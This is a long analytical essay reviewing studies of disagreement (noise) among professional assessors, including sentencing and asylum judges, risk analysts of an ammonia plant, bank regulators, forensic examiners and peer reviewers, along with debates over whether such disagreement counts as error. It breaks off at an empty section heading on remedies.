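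Heyes and Saberian acknowledged errors but maintained in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"* (2022) that their main estimates remained about the same size and statistically significant. David Roodman, an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, then reviewed the exchange in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*. He found no compelling evidence that heat had affected the judges. The corrected result depended on leaving out Chinese applicants, and nobody had explained why heat should matter for the other applicants in 2000–2004 but not in larger samples.

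Even a real association between temperature and court decisions may arise because heat affects people other than the judge. In *Temperature and Convictions*, Craigie and colleagues found more convictions on hot days in India, but could not tell whether heat had affected judges directly or changed how witnesses, defendants and prosecutors behaved.

The order of cases may have a small effect on asylum judges. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue reported in 2016 that judges were up to about 3 percentage points less likely to grant a claim if they had just granted the previous one. They attributed this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that one outcome makes the opposite more likely next time. Norris cites their work as compelling evidence that irrelevant factors affect judges, but he says the same of the Israeli parole study. The finding depends on strong and weak claims arriving in no particular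 order, which was not true of the parole hearings. Even if the finding is correct, the previous case affects a decision far less than the choice of judge does.

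## Several professionals assessing the same real risk

In most of the studies below, several assessors examined the same real thing, such as a chemical plant, a bank or a defendant, whereas asylum judges each hear different claims. But these assessors had to collect or model much of the evidence themselves instead of reading identical files, as the sentencing judges did. Their disagreement therefore includes differences of method. Two engineers may give different accident frequencies because one is more pessimistic, or because one counted a kilometre of pipe and the other counted fifty metres.

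### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

European law requires sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to give the authorities a risk analysis. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has twice had teams of specialists analyse a single plant to see how far their results would differ. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the first exercise, with 11 teams between 1988 and 1990, produced very large differences but did not reveal their sources in enough detail. One participant, the consultancy Technica, planned to analyse the plant twice, once quickly with its software's default settings and once in detail, according to the Commission's research database, CORDIS. Comparing two such analyses can show how much a result depends on the method when the analysts stay the same.

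The second exercise, the ASSURANCE project, ran from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from six countries analysed a real ammonia store. The teams included a regulator, a consultancy, a university and several research institutes. The store had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams visited the site, received the same documents and saw the answers to one another's questions.

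The teams agreed on eleven accidents to assess. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates for six of the accidents. Its last column shows the ratio after the teams had agreed on some basic facts about the plant and recalculated.

| Accident | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate | Ratio | Ratio after recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
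| Truck's unloading connection fails | Once in 270 years | Once in 6.7 million years | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| 10-inch pipe breaks | Once in 2,500 years | Once in 50 million years | 20,000 | 6 |
| Ship's unloading connection fails | Once in 170 years | Once in 240,000 years | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | Once in 4.3 million years | Once in 670 million years | 150 | 3,100 |
| 8-inch feed pipe leaks badly | Once in 4,800 years | Once in 200,000 years | 42 | 26 |
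| Pressurised storage tank ruptures | Once in 77,000 years | Once in 2 million years | 26 | 33 |

The extremes exaggerate the typical gap, as they did for the sentencing judges. Comparing every pair of teams on every accident gives a median ratio of 10 between their first estimates. The standard deviation is about 1.15 powers of ten, or a factor of 14. (Ratios suit these estimates better than relative differences, which can never exceed 200 percent, however far apart two numbers are.)

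One team gave the highest estimate for nine of the eleven accidents, which suggests level noise. On the eight accidents that all six teams estimated, level noise accounts for about a third of the noise variance and the residual accounts for the rest. The split was similar in the survey of 208 sentencing judges. The split for the accidents is a rough estimate because there were only six teams.

### Where the powers of ten came from

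The calculation for a pipe is simple:

breaks per year = length × breaks per metre per year × share of the year in use

For the 8-inch feed pipe, two teams used almost the same failure rate, about one break per 10 million metres per year. One counted 50 metres of pipe and the other 966, so their answers differed by a factor of 19. For the 10-inch pipe, one team assumed ammonia flowed through it for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was always in use. That difference alone changes the answer by a factor of 438.

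Some teams also included valves and flanges, or external damage, while others did not. The teams took failure rates from different databases, and sometimes chose different figures from the same database.

The teams then agreed on how much of each pipe to count, how many hours it was in use and how many deliveries arrived each year. For the five pipe accidents, the standard deviation fell from 1.2 powers of ten to 0.5 powers of ten, which is a factor of about 3. Over all eleven accidents, it fell from 1.15 to 0.84, and the median ratio between two teams' estimates fell from 10 to 5. So disagreement about these basic facts had accounted for nearly half of the noise variance.

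In Lauridsen and colleagues' figures, the estimates after recalculation still differed by a factor of about 600 for the ship's connection and 250 for a rupture of the ship's tank. For the truck's tank, the factor grew to 3,100 because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold. They nonetheless write that the range was basically one to two powers of ten, except for the truck's unloading connection.

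For the truck's unloading connection, one team divided the failure into four causes, such as the truck moving off by accident or a worker fitting a flange badly. Only one cause had a published failure rate, so the team guessed the other three, and the guesses made up most of its total. At ten deliveries a year, its estimate means one failure in about 4,800 deliveries, while the lowest estimate means one in 67 million. Lauridsen and colleagues treat the high figure as an outlier and note that the range would shrink to one or two powers of ten without it. But the team reached that figure by including causes for which nobody had data, and the exercise could not show whether the figure was wrong.

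Agreeing on the facts also changed what the teams were assessing. They settled on a length of 10 metres for every pipe, although the feed pipe ran for 966 metres inside the site. Their new answers were easier to compare but no longer covered the whole feed pipe.

The seventh team counted how many independent failures would have to coincide before each accident could happen, instead of estimating frequencies. Four of the other six teams considered failure of the ship's unloading connection the most likely accident, but the seventh put it among the least likely. It ranked a rupture of the truck's tank among the most likely, while nearly all the other teams put that last. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers reveals little about risk unless someone also judges how good each barrier is.

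The teams also disagreed about what "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank meant. Some assumed that the whole contents would escape at once, others that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one that 40 percent of the roof would break. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty in the final risk. In *ASSURANCE*, Hourtolou (2002), who took part in the French team, names expert judgment as the largest factor, by which he means the experience that lets an analyst choose realistic assumptions. The two explanations largely overlap, because an imprecise definition leaves more for the analyst to decide.

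### How the measure changes the apparent disagreement

Planners usually need a distance from a chemical plant within which they might forbid new houses. Dutch planners, for example, used the distance at which a year-round resident would have a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by an accident at a new plant. Five of the teams' estimates of this distance can be compared, and they range from 820 to 1,676 metres. Their standard deviation is about 29 percent of their average, half the percentage for the insurer's premiums.

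Risk falls steeply with distance, so a large change in an accident's frequency may move the line only a few hundred metres. The teams also added up the risks from many accidents, and the most frequent ones contribute most to the total. But the teams' distances agreed less closely for a higher risk, one in 100,000 a year, where they ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres.

Planners in some other countries ignored frequency and asked how far a dangerous concentration of gas could travel. For the rupture of one pressurised tank, the teams' estimates of how far a concentration that would kill 1 percent of people could travel ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For a ship's tank, the estimates ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, partly because the teams' assumptions about how much of the ammonia spilled on water would evaporate ranged from 8 to 60 percent.

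The teams also disagreed widely about deaths. At a frequency of one accident in 100,000 years, their estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000. The teams appear fairly consistent when compared only on the one-in-a-million distances, but very inconsistent when compared only on accident frequencies.

Teams may not realise how much their estimates differ. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's stated margin of error was significantly narrower than the range of the teams' best estimates.

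### Reviewers of a finished analysis

If separate modelling causes the disagreement, giving everyone the same finished analysis should reduce it. Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007) tried this in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*, with officials and risk specialists from nine countries that had recently joined the European Union or were about to. Each reviewed the same risk analysis of a maize-processing plant as an inspector would, and could replace any figure that seemed wrong.

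The plant used liquid sulphur dioxide, a toxic gas under normal conditions, which arrived in railway wagons holding 54 tonnes. One accident was a collision while workers exchanged an empty wagon for a full one. The original analysis multiplied ten exchanges a year by the chances of three human errors:

10 × 0.03 (barrier left open) × 0.00003 (old wagon still in place) × 0.00001 (driver exceeds the speed limit) = 9 collisions in 100 billion years

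The reviewers estimated the probability of a barrier being left open at 0.001 to 0.03, of a wagon still being in place at 0.000001 to 0.03, and of speeding at 0.0001 to 0.005. Their estimates of the collision's annual frequency ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 5 in 100,000, so the highest was 5 million times the lowest. The highest estimate is almost exactly the product of the highest figures for the three errors, so one reviewer was probably the most pessimistic on all three.

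Multiplying probabilities makes such disagreements much larger. If two reviewers differ by a factor of 30 on each of three probabilities, always in the same direction, their final estimates differ by a factor of 27,000. If each reviewer's deviations were unrelated across the probabilities, some would cancel out, but the final estimates would still vary more than the estimates of any single probability.

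Fabbri and colleagues concluded that opinions varied no less than in the earlier exercises, where teams had built their own analyses. This is weak evidence that sharing an analysis has no effect, because the plant, the accidents and the assessors also differed. Several of the accidents depended on rare human errors for which little data exists. The reviewers often lacked access to reliable failure databases, and the consultant who did the original analysis objected that some had relied on subjective views. The reviewers mostly agreed with the original frequencies for the accidents involving ethanol tanks.

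They also agreed much more on the qualitative parts of the analysis than on the numbers. They generally endorsed the descriptions and assumptions for the accidents selected for detailed analysis, with average scores above 3 on a scale from 1 to 4.

### Human error in nuclear control rooms

Human errors also contribute to the risk of nuclear accidents, so analysts estimate how likely a control-room crew is to fail at a task, such as isolating a leaking steam generator in time. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, published the overall conclusions of an international study that compared such estimates with what crews did in a simulator in Halden, Norway.

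Thirteen teams assessed 13 possible failures in two kinds of accident. Fourteen licensed crews took part in the simulations. The teams all received the same descriptions, procedures and information about the crews, and saw all the questions and answers. Their probabilities for a single failure often differed by a factor of ten or more.

Nearly every team used a different method, so the study could not separate differences between teams from differences between methods. A follow-up at an American training simulator assigned several teams to each method. Teams using the same method still disagreed substantially, so sharing a method does not remove the analyst's judgment.

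The simulator also allows a partial check of the estimates' accuracy, which the chemical plant studies lacked. If half the crews fail at a task, an estimate of 1 in 1,000 is clearly wrong. The check is much weaker for easier tasks. When none of 14 crews fails, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 19 percent, since 0.81¹⁴ is about 0.05. The result therefore cannot show whether an estimate of 1 in 100 was closer than one of 1 in 10,000.

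### State and federal regulators of the same banks

State and federal regulators take turns examining American banks chartered by a state, on a schedule fixed in advance, and rate each bank's soundness from 1 (best) to 5. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Both regulators examined the same banks over time, and because the schedule was fixed, the timing of federal exams did not depend on whether a bank was in trouble.

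Federal regulators downgraded banks about twice as often as state regulators did. This is level noise between institutions, because a bank's rating depended partly on which regulator's turn it was to assess the bank. Some states were also more lenient than others.

The examiners affected the evidence as well as the rating. Banks reported more bad loans and lower profits when the federal regulator was in charge, probably because its examiners made them recognise losses sooner. An experiment that gave both regulators the same accounts would miss this difference. But each regulator could see the other's latest rating, which may have made their ratings more similar.

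Agarwal and colleagues also found more bank failures in states whose regulators were more lenient than the federal ones. This suggests leniency delayed the correction of banks' problems, although regulators in states with weak banks might also have had reasons to be lenient. Like the asylum judges' grant rates, these averages do not show how often the two regulators would have disagreed about a particular bank.

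### Three examiners for one defendant

When a felony defendant's mental state is in doubt, Hawaii's courts appoint three psychologists or psychiatrists, who examine the defendant separately. Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini studied their reports in a series of papers between 2012 and 2017, the last with other colleagues. One paper covered 216 cases about competence to stand trial, the ability to understand the proceedings and help one's lawyer. Another covered 165 defendants whose sanity at the time of the crime was in question.

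| Question | All examiners agreed | Implied disagreement between two examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Is the defendant competent now? | 71% | 19% |
| Is the defendant competent after treatment? | 61% | 26% |
| Was the defendant sane during the crime? | 55% | 30% |
| Is a patient acquitted as insane ready for release under supervision? | Just over half | About 31% |

The last column shows the rate at which pairs disagree, which is two-thirds of the rate of split panels. When three people answer yes or no and are not unanimous, they split two to one, so two of the three possible pairs disagree. The figure for sanity is approximate because a few defendants had fewer than three reports. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time, so even 55 percent unanimity is well above chance but far from reliable.

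Examiners agreed most about a defendant's present abilities. To judge sanity, they had to reconstruct the defendant's state of mind from months earlier, and they disagreed more often when the defendant had been under the influence of drink or drugs. Decisions about release required them to predict the defendant's future behaviour. Competence after treatment also concerns present abilities, but these defendants had all been found incompetent before, so fewer cases were clear.

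Each examiner interviewed the defendant separately, and some may have had different records or met the defendant on a better day. Real changes in the defendant between interviews can therefore explain some of the disagreement about competence. They cannot explain disagreement about sanity, because that question concerns the defendant's mental state at the time of the crime.

Among patients whom the court released, about 70 percent of those whose examiners had disagreed were back in hospital within three years, compared with about a third of those whose examiners had all supported release. A court that appointed only one examiner would not have known which patients were in which group.

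### One data set, 29 teams

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) removed differences in evidence by giving 29 teams of researchers the same records of football players and referees. They asked the teams whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin.

Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, with darker-skinned players more likely to get a red card, and nine did not. All the teams expressed their result as an odds ratio, which is 1 if skin tone makes no difference and 2 if the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The two highest were very imprecise, and most estimates were much closer to the median.

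All the teams had the same data, so chance differences in data collection could not explain why their results differed. They used different statistical models and controlled for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position. The researchers' expertise, their prior beliefs and their colleagues' ratings of their methods did not explain the variation. The teams had commented on one another's methods before settling on their final analyses, so their results might have varied more if they had worked completely separately.

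The highest result was 3.3 times the lowest, a far smaller ratio than those for the ammonia plant. Here the organisers had already chosen the data and stated the question. This difference was still enough to change the conclusion, because the true effect was probably small and many estimates fell near the line between "significant" and "not significant".

### Ratings of published research

The largest of these studies, *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026), analysed 239,521 ratings of 193,128 papers by 12,649 experts. The ratings came from H1 Connect, where invited specialists recommend biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional.

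In the simplest analysis, the experts' general severity accounted for 26 percent of the variance in ratings, the papers for 18 percent, and the residual for 56 percent. The reliability of a single rating is therefore about 0.18, lower than the 0.25 that Sibony gives for performance reviews, partly because experts recommend only papers they consider good, so the papers differ little in quality.

Ward and colleagues then looked for pattern noise in the residual. Experts can attach tags to a paper, such as "new finding" or "good for teaching", and the researchers condensed these into six underlying dimensions. They let the weight of each dimension vary from expert to expert. In this analysis, differences between experts accounted for 61 percent of the variance, with 11.5 percent coming from severity and 49.5 percent from the weights. Papers and the journals that published them accounted for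 only 7 percent.

Few papers had several raters, which makes these shares uncertain. Ratings outnumbered papers by only 46,393, so at least 76 percent of the papers had a single rating. When only one expert rates a paper and calls it exceptional, the paper may be outstanding or the expert may simply have liked it. The estimate of how much papers differ therefore depends on the minority with two or more ratings, which may well be unusual.

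The experts also chose what to rate. An expert who recommends only outstanding papers will look lenient unless colleagues rate the same papers, which they seldom did. Ward and colleagues repeated the analysis using only papers with at least two experts, each of whom had rated at least two papers, which left about 76,000 ratings. The shares for papers, journals and weights hardly changed, but the share for severity fell, so the full data probably overstate level noise.

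The 49.5 percent for weights is less certain. The experts assigned the tags themselves, often to papers that nobody else tagged. An expert who first decides that a paper is exceptional and then ticks "new finding" will seem to give novelty a high weight, even though the rating led to the tag. Shuffling the tags reduced the share to 0.6 percent, so tags and ratings are related, but the test doesn't show which came first.

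The figures are also inconsistent. Ward and colleagues report that the whole model, with experts, papers, journals and tags, accounts for 42 percent of the variance, which is impossible if experts and papers alone account for 68 percent. They may have added up the variation in the experts' weights without allowing for how much the tags themselves vary. The simpler result, 26 percent for experts and 18 percent for papers, is better evidence that the choice of expert matters at least as much as the paper.

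### Shared files and separate analyses

Two assessors typically differed much more on the ammonia plant than in the studies with a common file. All the results can be compared as ratios of the higher figure to the lower one. A relative difference of 55 percent, for example, is a ratio of about 1.8.

| Assessors | What they shared | Median ratio between two assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Judges sentencing a bank robber | The full presentence report | 1.5 |
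| Investors valuing a stock | A one-page description and accounts | 1.5 |
| Underwriters quoting premiums | A detailed description of the risk | 1.8 |
| Ammonia plant teams, after recalculation | Documents, a site visit and agreed basic facts | 5 |
| Ammonia plant teams, first estimates | Documents and a site visit | 10 |

Separate analysis is only part of the reason. The frequencies of rare accidents span many powers of ten, while judges choose from a much narrower range of sentences. Relative to the differences between cases, the ammonia teams did no worse than the judges. On a logarithmic scale, the reliability of one team's first estimate is about 0.6, compared with 0.46 for a sentence in the survey of 208 judges. The teams could tell common accidents from rare ones fairly well, but they could not reliably say whether an accident's frequency was above or below a fixed limit.

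The best evidence on sharing facts comes from the two rounds at the ammonia plant, because the teams, the plant and the types of accident stayed the same. Agreeing on basic facts removed about 85 percent of the noise variance for pipes, where the teams had disagreed about lengths and hours of use. It removed less than a quarter of the variance for unloading connections, where they disagreed about which causes to include and had little data on most of them. For tanks, the variance rose slightly.

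Sharing more of the analysis can also spread its mistakes. At the maize plant, the original analysis assumed that workers would stop a sulphur dioxide leak within 20 minutes if the sensors worked. The reviewers mostly accepted this figure with little attention. When the organisers later tried delays of 40 minutes to two hours, the estimated risk rose sharply. The estimate was more sensitive to the delay than to other assumptions the reviewers had argued about at length.

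## When disagreement between assessors counts as error

Measuring how far underwriters or judges disagree does not settle whether they ought to agree. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise’*, blame noise for "frequent error and rampant injustice". Their argument that it is a flaw needs three premises:

- The assessors are interchangeable, so it should not matter which of them gets a case.
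- The case has one right answer, or at least one answer that the organisation wants.
- Errors in opposite directions do not cancel out.

All three are plausible for two radiologists looking for a fracture in the same X-ray, but each is doubtful for some other kinds of professional judgment.

### Panels chosen for their differences

In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman recommends noise audits for people "performing an interchangeable function", such as emergency physicians, federal judges or one insurer's underwriters. The members of many panels are not interchangeable. For example, an editor who sends a drug trial to a statistician and a cardiologist wants two different opinions. If the statistician scores the paper 20 out of 100 because the trial was too small, and the cardiologist scores it 80, the gap helps the editor find the problem,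 while the average of 50 reflects neither reviewer's opinion.

In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, Lee (2012) argues that researchers who treat low agreement among reviewers as damning overlook legitimate disagreement about how to interpret and apply a discipline's criteria. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) likewise attributes low agreement about grant proposals mainly to the many qualities reviewers must weigh, not to incompetence.

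However, different views of what makes research important cannot fully explain the disagreement. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, studied 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at PLOS ONE, a journal that asks reviewers to judge only whether the work is scientifically valid. The reliability of a single review was still 0.19, near the bottom of the 0.10 to 0.40 range they give for peer review in general. Some of this disagreement may be useful, since two reviewers can check different parts of a paper.

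An editor could find out how much of the disagreement is noise by replacing the statistician with another one. If the first thought the trial was too small and the second thinks it is large enough, that difference is noise, because the editor wanted a statistician's opinion, not one particular person's. The equivalent test for a whole panel is to give the same case to two panels chosen by the same rule.

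The experts who rated biomedical papers are a harder case, because they seemed to have lasting differences in the qualities they valued. Ward and colleagues point out that such disagreement becomes "structured variation" once a model includes each expert's tendencies. A reader who knows that one expert prizes novelty and another prizes clear teaching material can use both recommendations. But even predictable differences can be unwanted when a department's funding depends on one expert's rating, because the outcome then depends on which expert happens to be assigned, however consistent that expert is.

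### Predictions and values

A loan officer who estimates the chance that a borrower will default is making a prediction. If one officer estimates 5 percent for a large group of similar borrowers and another estimates 30 percent, the lender will eventually learn from the default rate who was closer. A prison sentence for forgery can't be checked this way, because no later event will show how long the forger deserved to serve.

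Kahneman and his co-authors separate predictive judgments from evaluative ones, which grade something or resolve a trade-off, as *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* explains. Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021) quotes them conceding that the error equation, which adds squared bias to squared noise, "does not apply to evaluative judgments". The reviewer asks how variation in criminal sentences can obscure a true signal if there is no true sentence.

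Sentences serve to deter, punish, reform and incapacitate, and Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, thinks judges can legitimately weigh these aims differently. He also denies that the average sentence deserves any special weight, since it minimises error only if error is measured as squared distance. Suppose five judges give 3, 5, 5, 7 and 20 years for the same crime. The average, 8, minimises the sum of the squared differences, while the median, 5, minimises the total difference in years, and the facts of the crime don't determine which measure to use.

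The charge of injustice survives this objection because it needs no right answer. Waldron (2008), in *Lucky in Your Judge*, imagines two conscientious judges who would sentence a forger and an armed robber as follows:

| | Forger | Robber |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 15 years | 30 years |
| Judge B | 5 years | 10 years |

If the forger comes before Judge A and the robber before Judge B, the forger serves 15 years and the robber 10, although both judges consider the robbery more serious. The result is unfair to the forger, though Waldron does not call either judge arbitrary, since each reasoned carefully about the right sentence.

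*What's Wrong with Sentencing Equality?*, by the law professors Bierschbach and Bibas, defends a procedural kind of equality, in which defendants have equal opportunities to argue for leniency, and considers even lotteries compatible with it. Waldron replies that facing equal odds is different from having like cases treated alike. His view is more convincing for sentencing, because the forger had every chance to argue for leniency and will still be in prison five years after the robber leaves.

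Waldron thinks the only remedy is to bind judges to the same standards, through guidelines or by having a single judge or panel pass every sentence. But the two judges in his own example need only a common scale, because Judge A's sentences are exactly three times Judge B's. They could adopt one without agreeing on the purpose of punishment. The 208 judges in the 1981 survey also disagreed about how serious robbery was compared with fraud, which a common scale would not resolve.

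Settled differences of principle are therefore noise when an institution owes people one answer, as a court applying one country's law does, but not among legislators, whose votes produce a single law for everyone. Waldron also notes that people sometimes value having different laws in different states of a federation, because the differences allow experiments. Residents can learn their state's law in advance, whereas a defendant usually cannot know which judge's principles will apply.

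Occasion noise is much harder to defend on principle. If a judge would give the same offender five years on Monday and eight on Friday, having learned nothing in between, the difference does not reflect a theory of punishment. Even Kay considers it intolerable for judges to be harsher before lunch than after.

Many assessments of risk combine a prediction with a value judgment. Two loan officers may both estimate an 8 percent chance of default, but one lends and the other refuses because she thinks the bank should take fewer risks. An audit that records only their decisions would not show that they agree about the borrower. The difference in their decisions is still noise if the bank wants all its officers to take the same attitude to risk, but better forecasting would not remove it. To do that, the bank has to state how much risk it will accept.

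*Shutting Out Noise* argues that defining noise as "unwanted" avoids the question of what makes a difference desirable, and does not explain why lenient judges count as noisy and average ones do not. The noise calculation counts harshness and leniency equally and uses the average only as a reference point. The objection matters more when someone chooses a remedy, because moving every judge to the average is a decision about how severe punishment should be.

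### Errors in opposite directions

Simple Justice's *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021), a post on a criminal lawyer's blog, quotes an example from Kahneman and his co-authors. If some of a company's recruiters favour men and others favour women, the company may have no overall bias, but it will make many bad hires. An insurer's pricing errors don't cancel out either, because it loses business when it overprices one policy and money when it underprices another.

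Opposite errors cancel when only the total matters. If one adjuster overestimates the cost of a claim by $20,000 and another underestimates a different claim by the same amount, the insurer still sets aside the right total. But if those estimates also guide its settlement offers, it may overpay one claimant and end up in a dispute with the other.

Competition can turn noise in premiums into a consistent loss. Customers shop around, so an insurer tends to win the business it has underpriced, which Kay calls the winner's curse. Suppose covering a risk costs $10,000 and a rival quotes $10,500. Half of an insurer's underwriters quote $8,000 and half quote $12,000. Their quotes average $10,000, but customers accept only the $8,000 quotes, so the insurer loses $2,000 on every policy it sells.

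Kay concludes that underwriters must understand their competitors and clients as well as the risk, and that nobody knows the correct premium even after a policy has ended. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why two underwriters at the same company, with the same client and competitors, quote such different prices.

### When one error costs ten times as much

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept that errors in opposite directions rarely do equal harm. Prospect quotes their example of a company estimating the maximum load of a lift, where "underestimation is costly, but overestimation would be catastrophic". The reviewer infers that a spread of judgments that includes the right one may be better than agreement on a wrong one. Whether it is better depends on how the harm grows with the size of the error.

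Suppose a lift can safely carry 1,000 kg, and two engineers estimate 950 and 1,250 kg. Underestimating costs $1 per kilogram, and overestimating costs $10 per kilogram. Their errors cost $50 and $2,500, an average of $1,275. If both adopt their average estimate of 1,100 kg, each error costs $1,000, so agreeing saves money even though the average is an overestimate, the more expensive kind of error. For any set of estimates, adopting the average lowers the average cost or leaves it unchanged, provided that each further kilogram of error costs at least as much as the one before.

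They would do even better if they agreed on a lower figure. Given these costs, the estimate with the lowest expected loss has only a 1 in 11 chance of being too high.

Now suppose that any overestimate makes the lift fall, and that every fall is equally bad, however large the overestimate. If the company uses each engineer's estimate for half of its lifts, half of them fall, whereas all of them fall if it uses the average of 1,100 kg for every lift.

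Noise has a similar all-or-nothing effect on decisions with a fixed limit. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards at any plant that scores above 50 for risk. One assessor scores each of 100 plants, of which 90 are safe and 10 are dangerous. Across assessors, the average score is 40 for each safe plant and only 45 for each dangerous one. Without noise, every plant would get its average score and none would exceed 50. If noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 16 percent of the safe plants and 31 percent of the dangerous ones will score above 50.

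| | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plants given needless safeguards | 14.3 | 0 |
| Dangerous plants missed | 6.9 | 10 |
| Total cost if either error costs 1 | 21 | 10 |
| Total cost if a missed danger costs 10 | 83 | 100 |

If missing a danger and requiring needless safeguards are equally harmful, eliminating noise halves the total harm. But it increases the total by a fifth if a missed danger does ten times as much harm as needless safeguards. Eliminating noise stops being beneficial when a missed danger is about 4.6 times as harmful.

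Noise is still a poor safety measure, since it catches only about three of the ten dangerous plants, and does so by luck. A regulator who knew that the scores were too low could remove the noise and lower the limit to 42.5, which would separate the two groups perfectly. Lowering the limit without removing the noise would leave a cost of about 76. But a noise audit cannot show the regulator that the scores are too low.

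Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that reducing noise would almost certainly reduce bias too, because procedures that make people examine the parts of a problem separately also make them less likely to jump to conclusions. That is plausible for those procedures, but the argument doesn't apply when people agree because they deferred to a boss or used the same faulty formula.

### Agreement without accuracy

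Assessors with similar training may agree because they share the same mistaken assumptions. Reviewers for PLOS ONE scored a manuscript about 0.11 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, for each step closer they were to its authors in the co-authorship network. Reviewers who shared a co-author with the authors were also more favourable than reviewers further away, although neither group had much to gain from favouritism. Teplitskiy and colleagues think the most likely reason is that connected scientists belong to the same school of thought.

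Teplitskiy and colleagues could not tell whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too strict. Still, a journal that chose all its reviewers from the authors' own school could expect higher scores and probably more agreement, even if the papers were no better. The researchers recommend choosing reviewers from different scientific networks, which may well increase measured disagreement.

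Using the same model can have a similar effect. Kay blames the financial crisis partly on bankers and regulators who replaced experienced judgment with risk models built on data that no longer applied. If several banks rely on one such model, their risk estimates will agree closely and the banks can fail together.

Shared mistakes are hard to prove when the reference answer is itself a judgment. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares three AI models' verdicts with human votes on which of two AI systems gave the better answer. All three models disagreed with the human vote in 15.8 percent of 2,351 comparisons, while only 3.5 percent would be expected if their disagreements were independent. The models may share a bias, but each reference was a single user's vote, and three competent judges would all disagree with a careless voter. When many votes on the same pair of systems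 were combined, so that individual carelessness averaged out, the models shared a wrong conclusion on only one of 23 pairs. The paper therefore does not treat the 15.8 percent as proof of shared error.

Assessors can also agree because a question is easy. In *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026), a group of AI advisers forecast prices. Their average error was 10.3 percentage points on the quarter of forecasts where they agreed most and 21.1 points on the quarter where they agreed least. Predicting no change did about as well on the same questions, with errors of 9.9 and 21.2 points. The advisers tended to agree when prices were about to move little, so their smaller error on those forecasts is not evidence of skill.

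### Living with some inconsistency

*Refugee Roulette* found enormous gaps between asylum officials' decisions. In his response, *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*, the legal scholar Stephen Legomsky asks whether the system can achieve consistency "at a price that is worth paying". His answer, quoted in WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008), is that people must sometimes tolerate unequal justice "because the alternatives are worse". He feared that politicians would respond by controlling adjudicators more tightly, perhaps by firing the outliers, and so weaken their independence further.

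Later events give this fear some support. The Washington Examiner reports that President Trump removed immigration judges with high grant rates, and judges now grant so few claims that they can rarely disagree. This drop in disagreement is not evidence that they have become better at recognising people who face persecution. Legomsky's argument is strongest against remedies that put pressure on judges, but it does not justify the gaps between judges in the same court.

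Another defence of discretion is that people deserve individual treatment. In the 1970s, Judge Marvin Frankel called for "a body of impersonal rules" to bind judges, as quoted in Heller's *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice*. The law professor Kate Stith and the federal judge José Cabranes objected to the sentencing guidelines that followed. According to a SuperSummary study guide, they held that "no mechanical solution can satisfy the demands of justice". Kay adds the example of England's exam boards, which replaced human assessment with algorithms during the pandemic. Public anger made the government abandon the scheme within days.

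This is a good argument against rules that ignore relevant facts, but a weak defence of noise. The judges in the 1974 experiment disagreed widely after reading the same full report on the same offender, so the offender's individual circumstances cannot explain their disagreement.

Kay also argues that standards have to evolve. A judge with no discretion, he writes, would still be applying the ancient Babylonian law of Hammurabi. He compares differences of judgment to the random variation that lets species adapt. But adaptation also requires a way to select the better variants. Insurers have one, since a company that misjudges risks loses money and its rivals can learn from the mistake. An immigration judge who refuses a claim, however, may never learn what happened to the applicant. Kay's argument therefore supports different methods at competing insurers better than different standards in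 neighbouring courtrooms.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept some noise. Sibony told McKinsey that reducing it is sometimes not worth the cost, and that people should correct biased algorithms rather than reject all algorithms. On a University of Chicago podcast, Sunstein said that a fair system should not let people gain or lose by the luck of who decides their case. Sunstein's argument is a better reply to Kay than the error equation, because it applies even when reasonable judges disagree about the right sentence.

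Other critics accept that noise matters but doubt the book's advice. In *Gaurav Sood’s review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, the statistician Andrew Gelman endorses Sood's complaint that its recommendations rest on a selective and uncritical reading of often weak research. This weakens the case for the remedies more than the evidence of disagreement, much of which comes from court records and published sentencing data. The economist Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib, sees a conflict between two of the remedies. The book recommends choosing open-minded people as judges and binding them with tighter rules, but those rules could discourage such people from taking the job or prevent them from using their open-mindedness. He also suggests that enforcing the law more reliably would reduce unequal treatment more than the same effort spent on sentencing.

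## Measures that reduce disagreement, and how far they work

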